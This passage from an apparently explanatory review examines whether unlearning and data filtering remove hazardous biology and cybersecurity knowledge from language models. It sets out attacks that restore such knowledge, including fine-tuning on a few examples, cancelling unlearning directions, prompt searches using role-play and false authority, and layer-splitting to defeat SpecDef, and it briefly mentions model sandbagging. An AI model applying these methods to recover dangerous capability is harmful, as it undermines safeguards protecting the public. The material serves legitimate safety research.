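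The results for the birthdays were different. No model could know them beforehand, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model on them. RMU again only hid the information. After the other two methods, the recovery ratio was below 35%, which suggests that most of the information was gone. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same retraining, so the retraining itself adds very little knowledge of them.

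This is the paper's most encouraging result for supporters of unlearning, but facts that a model picks up in a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to erase than facts it met throughout its main training. Many researchers test unlearning on invented facts they have just taught a model, and Deeb and Roger think such tests may overestimate how well a method would work on knowledge from the main run. However, they tried only one set of such facts.

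They also tested whether retraining could recover selectively hidden knowledge. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy was then 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the others. The suppressed facts must still have been intact, since the layers that held them were frozen. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on them to 83%.

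*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post on the same work, adds that the test should be fairly robust to sandbagging. The model trains on questions like those in the test, which pushes it to answer as well as it can. This avoids the weakness that Taylor and colleagues found in fine-tuning on other tasks.

The method could miss hidden knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not restore the others. A low score after retraining is therefore good evidence of removal, but not proof. The method also can't test for a skill such as writing code, which doesn't divide into independent facts. This is a serious limit for capability thresholds, because practical help with a weapon involves skill as well as facts.

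### Recovery across fields

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence that recovering unlearned knowledge involves more than teaching it to the model again. The paper studies close relatives of RMU, some of which replace its random direction with one that has a meaning, such as truthfulness or refusal. It focuses on side effects, but also reports attacks on the resulting models using the methods of Łucki and colleagues.

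In the version closest to RMU, which used a random direction, unlearning biology and cybersecurity together lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.9% to 26.8%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the biology forget set raised it to 59.0%, and fine-tuning on five from the cybersecurity forget set raised it to 58.1%. Text about computer security can't teach a model about pathogens, so the fine-tuning must have made accessible knowledge that was still in the model.

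Using biology to recover cybersecurity knowledge worked less well than the reverse. Five biology examples raised the cybersecurity score from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% before unlearning. Cancelling a direction worked out from biology text raised it to 41.2%. Unlearning had probably pushed both subjects in the same direction, so undoing the push for one undid much of it for the other. A company that removes several dangerous subjects in one run may be letting attackers choose which subject to start from.

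Training on up to a thousand Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge. This doesn't contradict the result that Łucki and colleagues got from ten general biology texts, because those texts were much closer to the forgotten subject. Dang and colleagues had also used Wikipedia as the retain set during unlearning, so the model already handled such text normally, and more training on it probably changed the weights little. If a developer fine-tunes an unlearned model on general text and sees no recovery, that is therefore very little evidence that the knowledge was removed.

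Their results also show the danger of relying on one attack. When the researchers used the truthfulness direction, five biology examples left the biology score at 25.3%. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but cancelling the unlearning direction in the same model gave a score of 62.8%. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask knowledge.

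### Searching for the right prompt

Most of these attacks require access to the model's weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service. The evidence on attacks that use only prompts is more mixed, and the studies are harder to trust.

Rybak and colleagues built a system, also called REBEL, in which one language model writes prompts to attack another. It keeps the prompts that come closest to revealing the answer and rewrites them, trying up to 4,220 prompts per question. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after six different kinds of unlearning, using 100 biology questions from WMDP. When asked directly, the unlearned models revealed between 21% and 32% of the answers, about what guessing would produce. REBEL raised this to 93% for the weakest method, which trains the model to say it doesn't know, and to 60% for NPO. For SimNPO and gradient difference, it reached only 33% and 31%.

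The attacking model sees the correct answer while it searches. This is reasonable for testing whether any prompt can produce the answer, but a real attacker wouldn't know the answer and couldn't tell which prompts were getting closer. With only four options, the attacking model may also have steered the target towards the right letter. Rybak and colleagues recovered less when they asked up to 1,000 times without rewriting the prompt, but this doesn't rule out steering. A better control would be to run the same search against a model that had never learned the material.

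The 84.3% recovery rate that eSecurity Planet reported comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Microsoft publicised it in November 2026 under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The study used fictional biographies rather than hazardous knowledge. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on facts about 200 invented authors, applied unlearning to the facts about two of them, and then asked 40 questions about those two in eight styles of attack, including role-play and false claims of authority.

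The table shows results on a standard test, forget quality, alongside the success of the attacks. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model's behaviour matches that of a model never trained on the two authors, and higher is better.

| Unlearning method | Forget quality with ordinary questions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
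| AltPO, which trains in plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

A model that looks almost identical to one that never knew the facts appears to reveal them three times out of four. Some of the answers are convincing. For example, a model unlearned with SimNPO repeated one author's birthplace word for word when told the question was for academic research.

The percentages are less reliable than the examples. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and found seven judged correctly. In one of the errors, the tested model had invented occupations for an author's parents, and the answer scored 0.739. A model that had never seen the biographies would also invent answers, and some would presumably count as successes. Gupta and colleagues do not report an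 attack score for such a model, so the 72.8% to 84.3% has no baseline, and nobody can calculate from it what fraction of the knowledge was recovered.

Rybak and colleagues attacked the same benchmark and succeeded against RMU only 16.5% of the time. They used a smaller model, made it forget 20 authors rather than two, and used a different judge, so the studies don't conflict directly. But a gap that large suggests the headline figure depends a good deal on the test setup.

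Diamant and colleagues' results are more favourable to RMU. On biology, no prompt attack raised an RMU model's score above 36.4%. Two of their three attacks don't need access to the model's weights, and these rarely recovered knowledge with any unlearning method. The main exception was ELM, which trains a model to avoid sounding like an expert. Placing ordinary biology exam questions and answers before the test question raised the score of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B from 26.6% to 55.8%.

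This is some support for giving RMU credit against people who can only type prompts, but the RMU models also lost a lot of safe knowledge close to the hazardous subject. On 100 harmless expert-level biology questions, Zephyr-7B fell from 98% to 47% and Llama-3-8B from 100% to 26%. The resistance is also uncertain. Łucki and colleagues' optimised prefix had raised the same published copy of Zephyr-7B to 53.9%, while Diamant and colleagues reached only 36.4% with the same type of attack, so how well someone runs an attack can evidently matter as much as which attack they choose.

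### What a defender of unlearning can say

Some recovery experiments give the attacker too much help. Anyone who already has the papers in the forget set can read them, and may gain little from a model trained on them. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so its later answers don't show what knowledge it had before the test. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar criticism of attacks that feed a model optimised numbers instead of words.

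This objection is strong against the simplest relearning tests, in which an attacker trains on the whole forget set. It is much weaker against Deeb and Roger, whose test facts were independent of the training facts, and against the recovery of biology knowledge from cybersecurity text. It does not apply to the ten general biology examples. An attacker with five hazardous papers may also want to know what is in the other thousand, and a model whose knowledge was only suppressed could supply it.

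Multiple-choice scores may also overstate how much knowledge returns. Łucki and colleagues counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability of the four, even if the model would have refused to answer or written nonsense, and recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. But developers use the same kind of score to show that unlearning worked. If the score is too crude for a rise from 30% to 62% to prove that the knowledge returned, the earlier fall from 64% to 30% doesn't prove that it was removed.

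The better defence is that the experiments covered small models and mostly older methods. The attacked models had at most about eight billion weights, and RMU dates from early 2024. Developers have since built methods specifically to resist relearning, and RMU's failures don't show that those will fail too. A larger model may have learned the same fact from many more documents, which could make the fact harder to erase. But it may also have more room to separate hazardous knowledge from related safe knowledge, which could make erasure easier. None of these studies tested the effect of size, so a company with a frontier model would have to run the attacks on its own model to find out.

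## Whether recovery can be made expensive

A developer can make the model hard to train, so that an attacker needs many more steps to recover hazardous knowledge. It can also try to remove the knowledge, or never let the model learn it, so that the attacker has to teach the subject from the beginning. Attempts to make models resist training have mostly failed once other researchers varied the attack. Removing or withholding the knowledge has held up better, but recent work on protein models shows that a subject a model never learned can still be easy to teach.

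### Rehearsing the attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed letting the defence practise against the attacker. In each round of their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), engineers simulate several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measure how harmful the model has become. They then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces, which in slightly simplified form is

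$$L_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\left[L_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta)\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the original weights, *a* is an attack drawn from the rehearsed set *A*, and *L*<sub>TR</sub> measures the harmfulness of the model after the attack. RMU, by contrast, changes the model's current behavior without optimizing for its behavior after an attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks differed in their data, learning rate, training algorithm and the share of the weights they changed. Most of them defeated earlier safeguards, while TAR withstood a wide range of them. TAR did less well against attacks that train only a small set of parameters, and against some learning rates outside the range simulated during its training.

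Those exceptions turned out to matter. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues argued that such claims fail under modest changes to the attack. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues write in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that this paper and another by Che and colleagues found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* extends the criticism to SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

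A defence trained against a fixed set of attacks learns to stop those, but a real attacker can use others. TAR is now mainly a historical example, but later methods have had the same problem.

### Unlearning built to resist relearning

Several newer unlearning methods are designed to resist recovery. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for weights that an attacker can shift slightly without changing the model's answers much. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful material. Sondej and Yang (2025) present a third method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, as both robust and non-disruptive.

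A more recent attempt comes from Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, published in November. Their method, BECON, tries to put the model on a plateau where the attacker's first steps achieve little. Let *L*<sub>H</sub> be the model's error on the hazardous material, which an attacker wants to reduce, and let θ′ be the weights after one small step of length ρ in the attacker's best direction. The attacker's gain from that step is roughly

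$$L_H(\theta) - L_H(\theta') \approx \rho\,\lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert$$

where the last factor is the steepness of the slope at the released weights. BECON trains the model to make this gain small. It also makes the slope change much faster in some directions than in others. A step small enough to be safe in the sharpest direction then makes hardly any progress in the flattest one.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the unlearning method NPO to Zephyr-7B with and without BECON. Both versions scored about 26% on the WMDP biology questions before relearning. After three passes through the relearning data, the version without BECON scored 51%, while the version with BECON still scored 26%. In a second test, with 60 relearning examples, the scores were 63% without BECON and 36% with it. The original Zephyr-7B scored about 64% in the experiments of Łucki and colleagues, so relearning in the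 second test restored nearly all of the lost accuracy without BECON and perhaps a quarter of it with BECON.

These are good results, but the attacks were small. The same paper tests a different protection, refusal training, more severely on Llama-2-7B. After five passes of fine-tuning on harmful examples, a moderation model flagged 1% of the BECON model's answers to malicious prompts, rising to 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50. After 100 passes, BECON, TAR and RepNoise were all between 52% and 56%. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. There is little reason to expect biology unlearning to hold up better if the attacker keeps fine-tuning.

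### Searching over learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too low changes almost nothing, and one that is too high damages the model. A tester who tries only one rate can therefore mistake a badly chosen rate for a strong defence.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, checked ten earlier defences for this mistake. They fine-tuned each protected model at up to five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest, and counted the steps until its WMDP biology score passed 60%. They stopped after about 510 steps. The table shows six of the defences and the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B.

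| Model | Score before the attack | Result at the lowest rate | Fewest steps to pass 60% at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | Passed 60% after 120 steps | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% at the end | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% at the end | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% at the end | 40 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% at the end | 43 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% at the end | 66 |
| Unmodified | 48.2% | Passed 60% after 93 steps | 10 |

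TAR seems almost impossible to break at the lowest learning rate. At a rate five times higher, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at the two highest rates it did so after 66. That is very little training, though TAR still did better than every other unlearning method in the comparison. SAM, which researchers added to NPO to resist relearning, lasted three steps longer than plain NPO by the measure in the last column.

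The training also raised the unmodified model's score from 48% to above 60%, so it did more than restore lost knowledge. Some of that rise may have come from practice with the subject or the style of the questions, so the table is a poor guide to how much knowledge each method had left in the weights. For a capability threshold, though, the important measure is how soon a model crosses it again, and all the unlearned models did so quickly.

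Rosati and colleagues did not include Sondej and Yang's method in this comparison, and BECON appeared nine months after it. Neither has passed the same test, so a developer relying on either would have to run a comparable search.

### Why an attacker can undo slow training

Rosati and colleagues also explain why a defence that only slows training is likely to fail. For one of the fastest general training methods, under idealised conditions, the number of steps *k* that guarantees an error within ε of the best possible is

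$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

where θ₀ is the released model, θ\* is the set of weights the attacker is trying to reach, and *L* describes how sharply the slope can change. A defender who wants *k* to be large can move the model further from the attacker's goal or increase *L*. The defender could also look for places where training gets stuck. Rosati and colleagues argue that such traps are rare and easy to escape, and that a model with broad training already sits close to the weights it needs for most tasks. That leaves *L*.

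Their own defence, SpecDef, shows how difficult retraining can become. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input more in some directions than others. SpecDef multiplies the largest stretching factors in a few layers by a huge number, then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay practically the same. But any training step of normal size now pushes the weights far from useful values, and a step small enough to avoid this is too small to have any effect. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to retrain an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B wrecked the model instead of restoring its knowledge of biology.

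An attacker who understands the trick can reverse it. If the largest stretching factor is *M*, the attacker splits each layer into *k* layers, each of which stretches by only

$$M^{1/k}$$

Here *k* counts layers, not training steps. A factor of one million becomes three factors of 100, and ordinary training works again. The attacker's model gets larger, in proportion to *k*. The defender has to multiply *M* many times over to force the attacker to add a few more layers. On a small model with 360 million parameters, a multiplier of 100,000 forced the attacker to make the model about four times as large, and a multiplier of 10 million about ten times. With the larger multiplier, the attacker's memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes.

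Rosati and colleagues then prove that, under standard assumptions about how such networks behave, a defender can increase *L* without limit only by changing the weight matrices. Every defence that works by increasing *L* is therefore vulnerable to this attack. They conclude that such methods may stop accidents and deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but not well-resourced ones.

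The proof sets a limit on how much a developer can gain by making training slow. It does not show that knowledge cannot be removed, or that an attacker can restore it without supplying it again. A model that really lacks a subject might be far from the attacker's goal, and the claim that this distance is always short rests on experience with ordinary fine-tuning. Experiments are needed to find out how much removal can increase the distance.

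### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

In distillation, engineers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often use this to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether it could also keep hazardous knowledge from passing to the student.

In their first experiment, they trained a small model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.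 Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs while one of them retains a language in its weights.

In practice a developer has no model completely free of the unwanted knowledge to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher and a randomly initialised one as the student. The student learns only what the teacher's outputs show. In attacks of up to 500 steps at several learning rates, the students resisted relearning for much longer than their teachers, and in some cases nearly matched a model trained without the unwanted material. The protection depended on how well the teacher had been unlearned. Distillation gave less protection after RMU, which had damaged the wanted arithmetic skills and left some of the unwanted ones.

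Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also developed a version in which the developer only partly erases the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy, from none at 0 to all at 1. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the removed knowledge harder to recover but required more of this training. At the method's strongest setting, the knowledge was as hard to recover as from a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% of the compute that retraining would take. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

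Training the larger gpt-oss model took roughly $4 million of computing at the price assumed earlier, so if the same proportion held, the developer would pay $2.4 million to $3.2 million. Ordinary unlearning costs a small fraction of that. A company that was going to distil the model anyway could justify the expense more easily.

The evidence on hazardous knowledge is thinner than the evidence on Korean and arithmetic. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with α at 0.25 and distillation data equal to 0.015% of the original training corpus. Relearning was slower in biology and cybersecurity across seven kinds of attack. But the model scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the drop to the short repair phase and expect a company with more computing power to do better. That is plausible,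 though nobody has shown it on a large model.

Even if distillation works perfectly, it gives the developer roughly the model that filtering the training data would have produced. Restoring hazardous knowledge to a distilled model is therefore at most about as hard as teaching it to a filtered one.

### Keeping the material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough test of filtering in language models. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without material related to biological threats. To find this material, they had a language model list key terms from the WMDP forget set for biology, a collection of 24,453 scientific papers. The stricter of their two filters discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main corpus. The other sent some of the flagged documents to a trained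 classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can do well above chance without knowing any biology. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format, and filtering did not harm their general abilities.

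For the relearning attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as the best post-training protections tested. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those protections but had no such effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

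O'Brien and colleagues do not regard 10,000 steps as a large budget, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues, who carried out the protein study, estimate that one such run costs about $50 and treat this as the cost of reversing the safeguard. But the models substantially resisted that run, so $50 is better understood as the price of the largest attack O'Brien's team tried, and full recovery may cost more.

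Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result from the same strictly filtered model. It started at 40.8% on their version of the test and reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at one learning rate. At three times that rate, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, only about twice as long as TAR lasted. The two studies scored their models differently, and O'Brien's team had removed the questions a model can answer by spotting patterns, so part of the rapid rise may reflect better guessing. Still, the gap between 126 steps and 10,000 is too wide for a developer to rely on the larger number without repeating the attack at other learning rates.

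Filtered models also answered questions about biological threats well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the processing of hazardous text much as RMU does, reduced this ability. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. Adding documents with deliberate errors about biology to the training data did not help either. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents familiarised the models with the subject.

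Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that filtering can be selective, but does not estimate how hard it would be to recover the removed knowledge. Chen and colleagues used a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained a medium-sized model from scratch. It scored 30.8% on WMDP, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered model. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering cut the above-chance score by a third, with no significant loss elsewhere. But the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, and Chen and colleagues left recovery by fine-tuning to future work.

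Some researchers try to get the benefits of filtering without discarding the data. They train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a small, known part of its weights, for example by blocking updates to the rest whenever the model trains on hazardous text. The developer deletes that part before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) describes one such method. According to Maiwald and colleagues, one advantage over filtering is that a single training run produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This would suit the two-channel arrangement that Li and colleagues proposed for RMU, though teaching the hazardous knowledge to the reduced model would be at most as hard as teaching it to a model that had never held it.

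### What it costs to teach a protein model about viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, set out to measure that difficulty directly. Their study, which the institute published on October 26, 2026, uses protein language models. These models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Biologists use them to study and design proteins, and developers usually release the weights openly.

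The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public database of almost 50 million protein sequences. The narrowest of four filters removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.1% of the database. The second removed proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes (0.3%), the third removed all viral proteins (0.9%), and the widest also removed their close relatives from other organisms (4.8%). At the largest size, the team trained only an unfiltered model and versions with the two widest filters.

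They compared filtered and unfiltered models on three tasks:

- predicting hidden amino acids
- predicting how mutations affect a protein
- predicting which parts of a folded protein touch

Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins, and larger models got worse by more. The mutation score is a correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Removing all viral proteins lowered this score by 0.124 for the largest model and 0.068 for the next largest, with no clear effect on smaller ones. The largest model's accuracy on contacts within viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points. Performance on other proteins barely changed, and sometimes improved on contacts.

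The loss varied widely by virus family. Retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's decline on hidden amino acids, while some other families showed almost no decline. Filtering can't reduce performance much on families that a model would have predicted poorly anyway.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld and recorded when each caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the cost of catching up for models trained with the widest filter, at the study's assumed price of $4 an hour for an H100 processor. The costs are ranges because the models were measured only at intervals.

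| Parameters | Hidden amino acids | Effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

Recovery only slightly reduced the model's performance on other proteins. When the team left retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data, the model regained the rest of its lost performance with about the same reduction on other proteins.

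Training on the withheld proteins teaches the models new material, so this experiment differs from those in which ten harmless examples restored unlearned biology. The models seem to have lacked much of this knowledge. With the narrower filters, performance fell mostly on the virus families the team had removed, which suggests that the models could not generalize to them from other families. Some knowledge remained, because fine-tuning the largest model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins also improved its predictions for viral ones. Scale, an AI company that tested filtered biological models with several universities and safety groups, similarly warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the models' hidden layers.

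Even so, recovery was cheap mainly because the models had already learned a great deal about proteins. The original training run used about 240 times as many tokens as the longest fine-tuning run, so it would have cost roughly $19,000 at the same price per token. The attacker paid at most $79 to add the missing knowledge. A model can therefore lack knowledge of a subject and still be cheap to teach, because it keeps the general ability needed to learn it. Under a rule based on recovery cost, even proof that unlearning had completely erased a subject would not earn credit if the attacker had the data and a few hundred dollars.

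### Why language models may be different

The biggest difference is probably the data. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, sorted by species and in the format the model needs, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left the cost of collecting them out of the $80. Hazardous text is scattered, and someone has to recognise what is useful and correct. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert input, and expect a truly dangerous one to be even harder to assemble. Computing may therefore be a small part of the recovery cost for a language model.

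Larger models also cost more to restore. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost of restoring a model's ability to predict hidden amino acids rose three- to sixfold, roughly in proportion to model size. If that continued, a model a hundred times larger would need about $8,000 of computing. This would deter a casual user, but it is well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allowed a novice and far below OpenAI's seven-figure budget. The extrapolation is weak because the team trained each model only once and used a single design. They also found that larger protein models needed more tokens to recover, as a share of their original training, whereas Rathi and Radford had earlier found otherwise for language models.

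In another respect, a language model would be easier to restore, because its training data is harder to filter. Database labels show which proteins come from viruses, so a filter for protein data can be nearly exact. Paragraphs that would help with a weapon have no such label, so a filter will miss some of them. Maiwald and colleagues also tested only one kind of attack, full fine-tuning on the withheld sequences, so an easier method may exist even for protein models.

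## Whether a model that lacks the knowledge lacks the capability

Even if a developer has removed the hazardous knowledge completely and nobody retrains the model, the developer still has to show that the model can no longer give dangerous help. A capability threshold concerns what people can do with a model, whereas a benchmark like WMDP measures what the model knows.

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge from capability. Knowledge, such as a fact or a pattern, is usually local. A capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together, often across several fields, so it is spread more widely through the weights. Removing one piece might disable the capability or might hardly affect it. The capability can survive if a user supplies the missing facts, if the model infers them from what it still knows, or if the capability depended more on skill than on facts.

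### Supplying the facts in the prompt

Language models can use information that they meet for the first time in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this makes unlearning insufficient for controlling what a model helps with. Let *M* be the original model, *M̂* the unlearned one, and *X̂* a set of questions about the removed material. An attacker looks for a context *c*, such as a few pages of text, for which

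$$\hat{M}(c + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

When an attacker puts the removed material in the prompt, the unlearned model answers about as well as the original did without it. The attacker doesn't change the weights, so resistance to fine-tuning offers no protection. Shumailov and colleagues point out that this also works against exact unlearning, which leaves a model equivalent to one retrained without the material. A model can read a document in a prompt even if it never saw that document in training. They conclude that developers also need filters on prompts and answers. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiments.

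O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Experts were supposed to know the answers already, while nonexperts were supposed to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one.

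Someone could probably use the same method to raise the invented 35-point model's score above 60, by attaching the right paper to each question. That score would be weaker evidence of danger than it appears, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone holding the abstract. It would show that the model can read, but not much about whether the model adds anything to the paper. O'Brien and colleagues argue similarly that if a model can look up hazardous information with search tools, a person can too, so the model probably offers limited extra help.

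That reply works when the document contains the answer in a form the reader can use. A novice with technical papers may not know which of them matter, how to adapt a procedure to the equipment at hand, or why an experiment failed. A model that could explain these things would add a good deal to the papers, and the open-book test did not measure that kind of help. It would be more informative to compare novices who have both the documents and the model with novices who have only the documents.

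The developer of a closed model has some control over this route, because it can scan the text users paste in and limit what a search tool returns. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to whatever sources they like. Circuit breaking, the post-training method that made O'Brien's filtered models worse at using a supplied passage, works without such control, at least until someone fine-tunes the model. But a virologist who pastes in a paper would get the same poor reading of it as an attacker.

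O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for in-context learning. A company could serve a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses) only for trusted users. Li and colleagues proposed giving such users the original model, but with a restricted database, the company might not need to keep a second, more dangerous set of weights.

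### Working the facts out from nearby knowledge

Shumailov and colleagues explain inference with an example about animals. They treat the smallest facts, such as being big or having a tail, as axioms, and concepts as theorems built from them. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who removes "tiger" leaves every part of its definition in place, so a user can rebuild the concept by describing it. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model could then no longer reason about zebras. A developer who wants a model to answer school chemistry questions but not help with explosives has the same problem.

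Barez and colleagues worry that the rebuilt capability could be harder to deal with than the original. A model that has lost one route to a toxic chemical might propose another that starts from materials the developer had not thought to monitor. They report no experiment in which this happened.

For specific facts, though, experiments so far suggest that models can't easily infer what was withheld from them. O'Brien's filtered models retained general biology knowledge but scored at about chance on WMDP questions when they could not compare the options. They should have done better if the answers were easy to infer from that knowledge. Many of the questions concern what researchers observed in particular experiments, which nobody can deduce from a textbook. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models likewise did worst on the virus families withheld from their training.

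These models were small, though, and small models are poor at inference. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, gave them no instruction training, and tested them on single questions. A frontier model that reasons at length before answering is much more likely to work out missing knowledge that can be inferred. OpenAI's finding that extra biology training gave o4-mini no relative advantage over gpt-oss suggests that general ability can make up for some missing biology. A developer therefore can't assume that O'Brien's result holds for a larger model, particularly for procedures, which follow from general principles more often than experimental findings do.

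### What removal takes from legitimate users

Removing more of the surrounding subject could make it harder for a model to infer the missing knowledge, but people with legitimate uses need that subject too. RMU damaged models' knowledge of basic virology, computer security and harmless expert-level biology, which affects medical students and network administrators as much as attackers.

Barez and colleagues rank unlearning cases from easy to hard. The easiest is knowledge a developer can trace to particular training examples, followed by knowledge spread over many documents. The hardest are abilities that emerge from several basic skills and have no identifiable source in the training data, and knowledge whose danger depends on who is asking. The details of a software flaw, for instance, are essential to the person repairing it and useful to the person attacking it, and unlearning changes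 the weights for both.

Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost detailed knowledge of security flaws and so fails to recognise and avoid them in new settings. Such a model might write a flaw into a customer's program. By the same reasoning, a model without knowledge of a dangerous pathogen could fail to recognise a request about it, and answer when it should refuse. A developer who relies on both refusals and unlearning would need to check that unlearning had not weakened the refusals.

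Classifiers can make finer distinctions than unlearning can. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's classifiers let users search for flaws in source code, which helps programmers secure their own products. They block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers carry out more often, but verified defenders can apply for exemptions. Both searches draw on much the same understanding of how software fails, so a developer could hardly remove the ability to do one from the weights and keep the other.

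None of this rules out narrow removal. If a small number of specific facts accounts for much of the danger, a developer could delete them with little effect on other users. How much this helps would depend on how much those facts contribute to what an attacker can do.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory

In biology, the answer depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain in the lab and can't easily learn from text. If novices fail because they lack this skill, they will mostly fail with or without a model's facts, so removing those facts makes little difference. If they fail because they get bad advice, correct knowledge would help them a great deal, and a model without it is safer.

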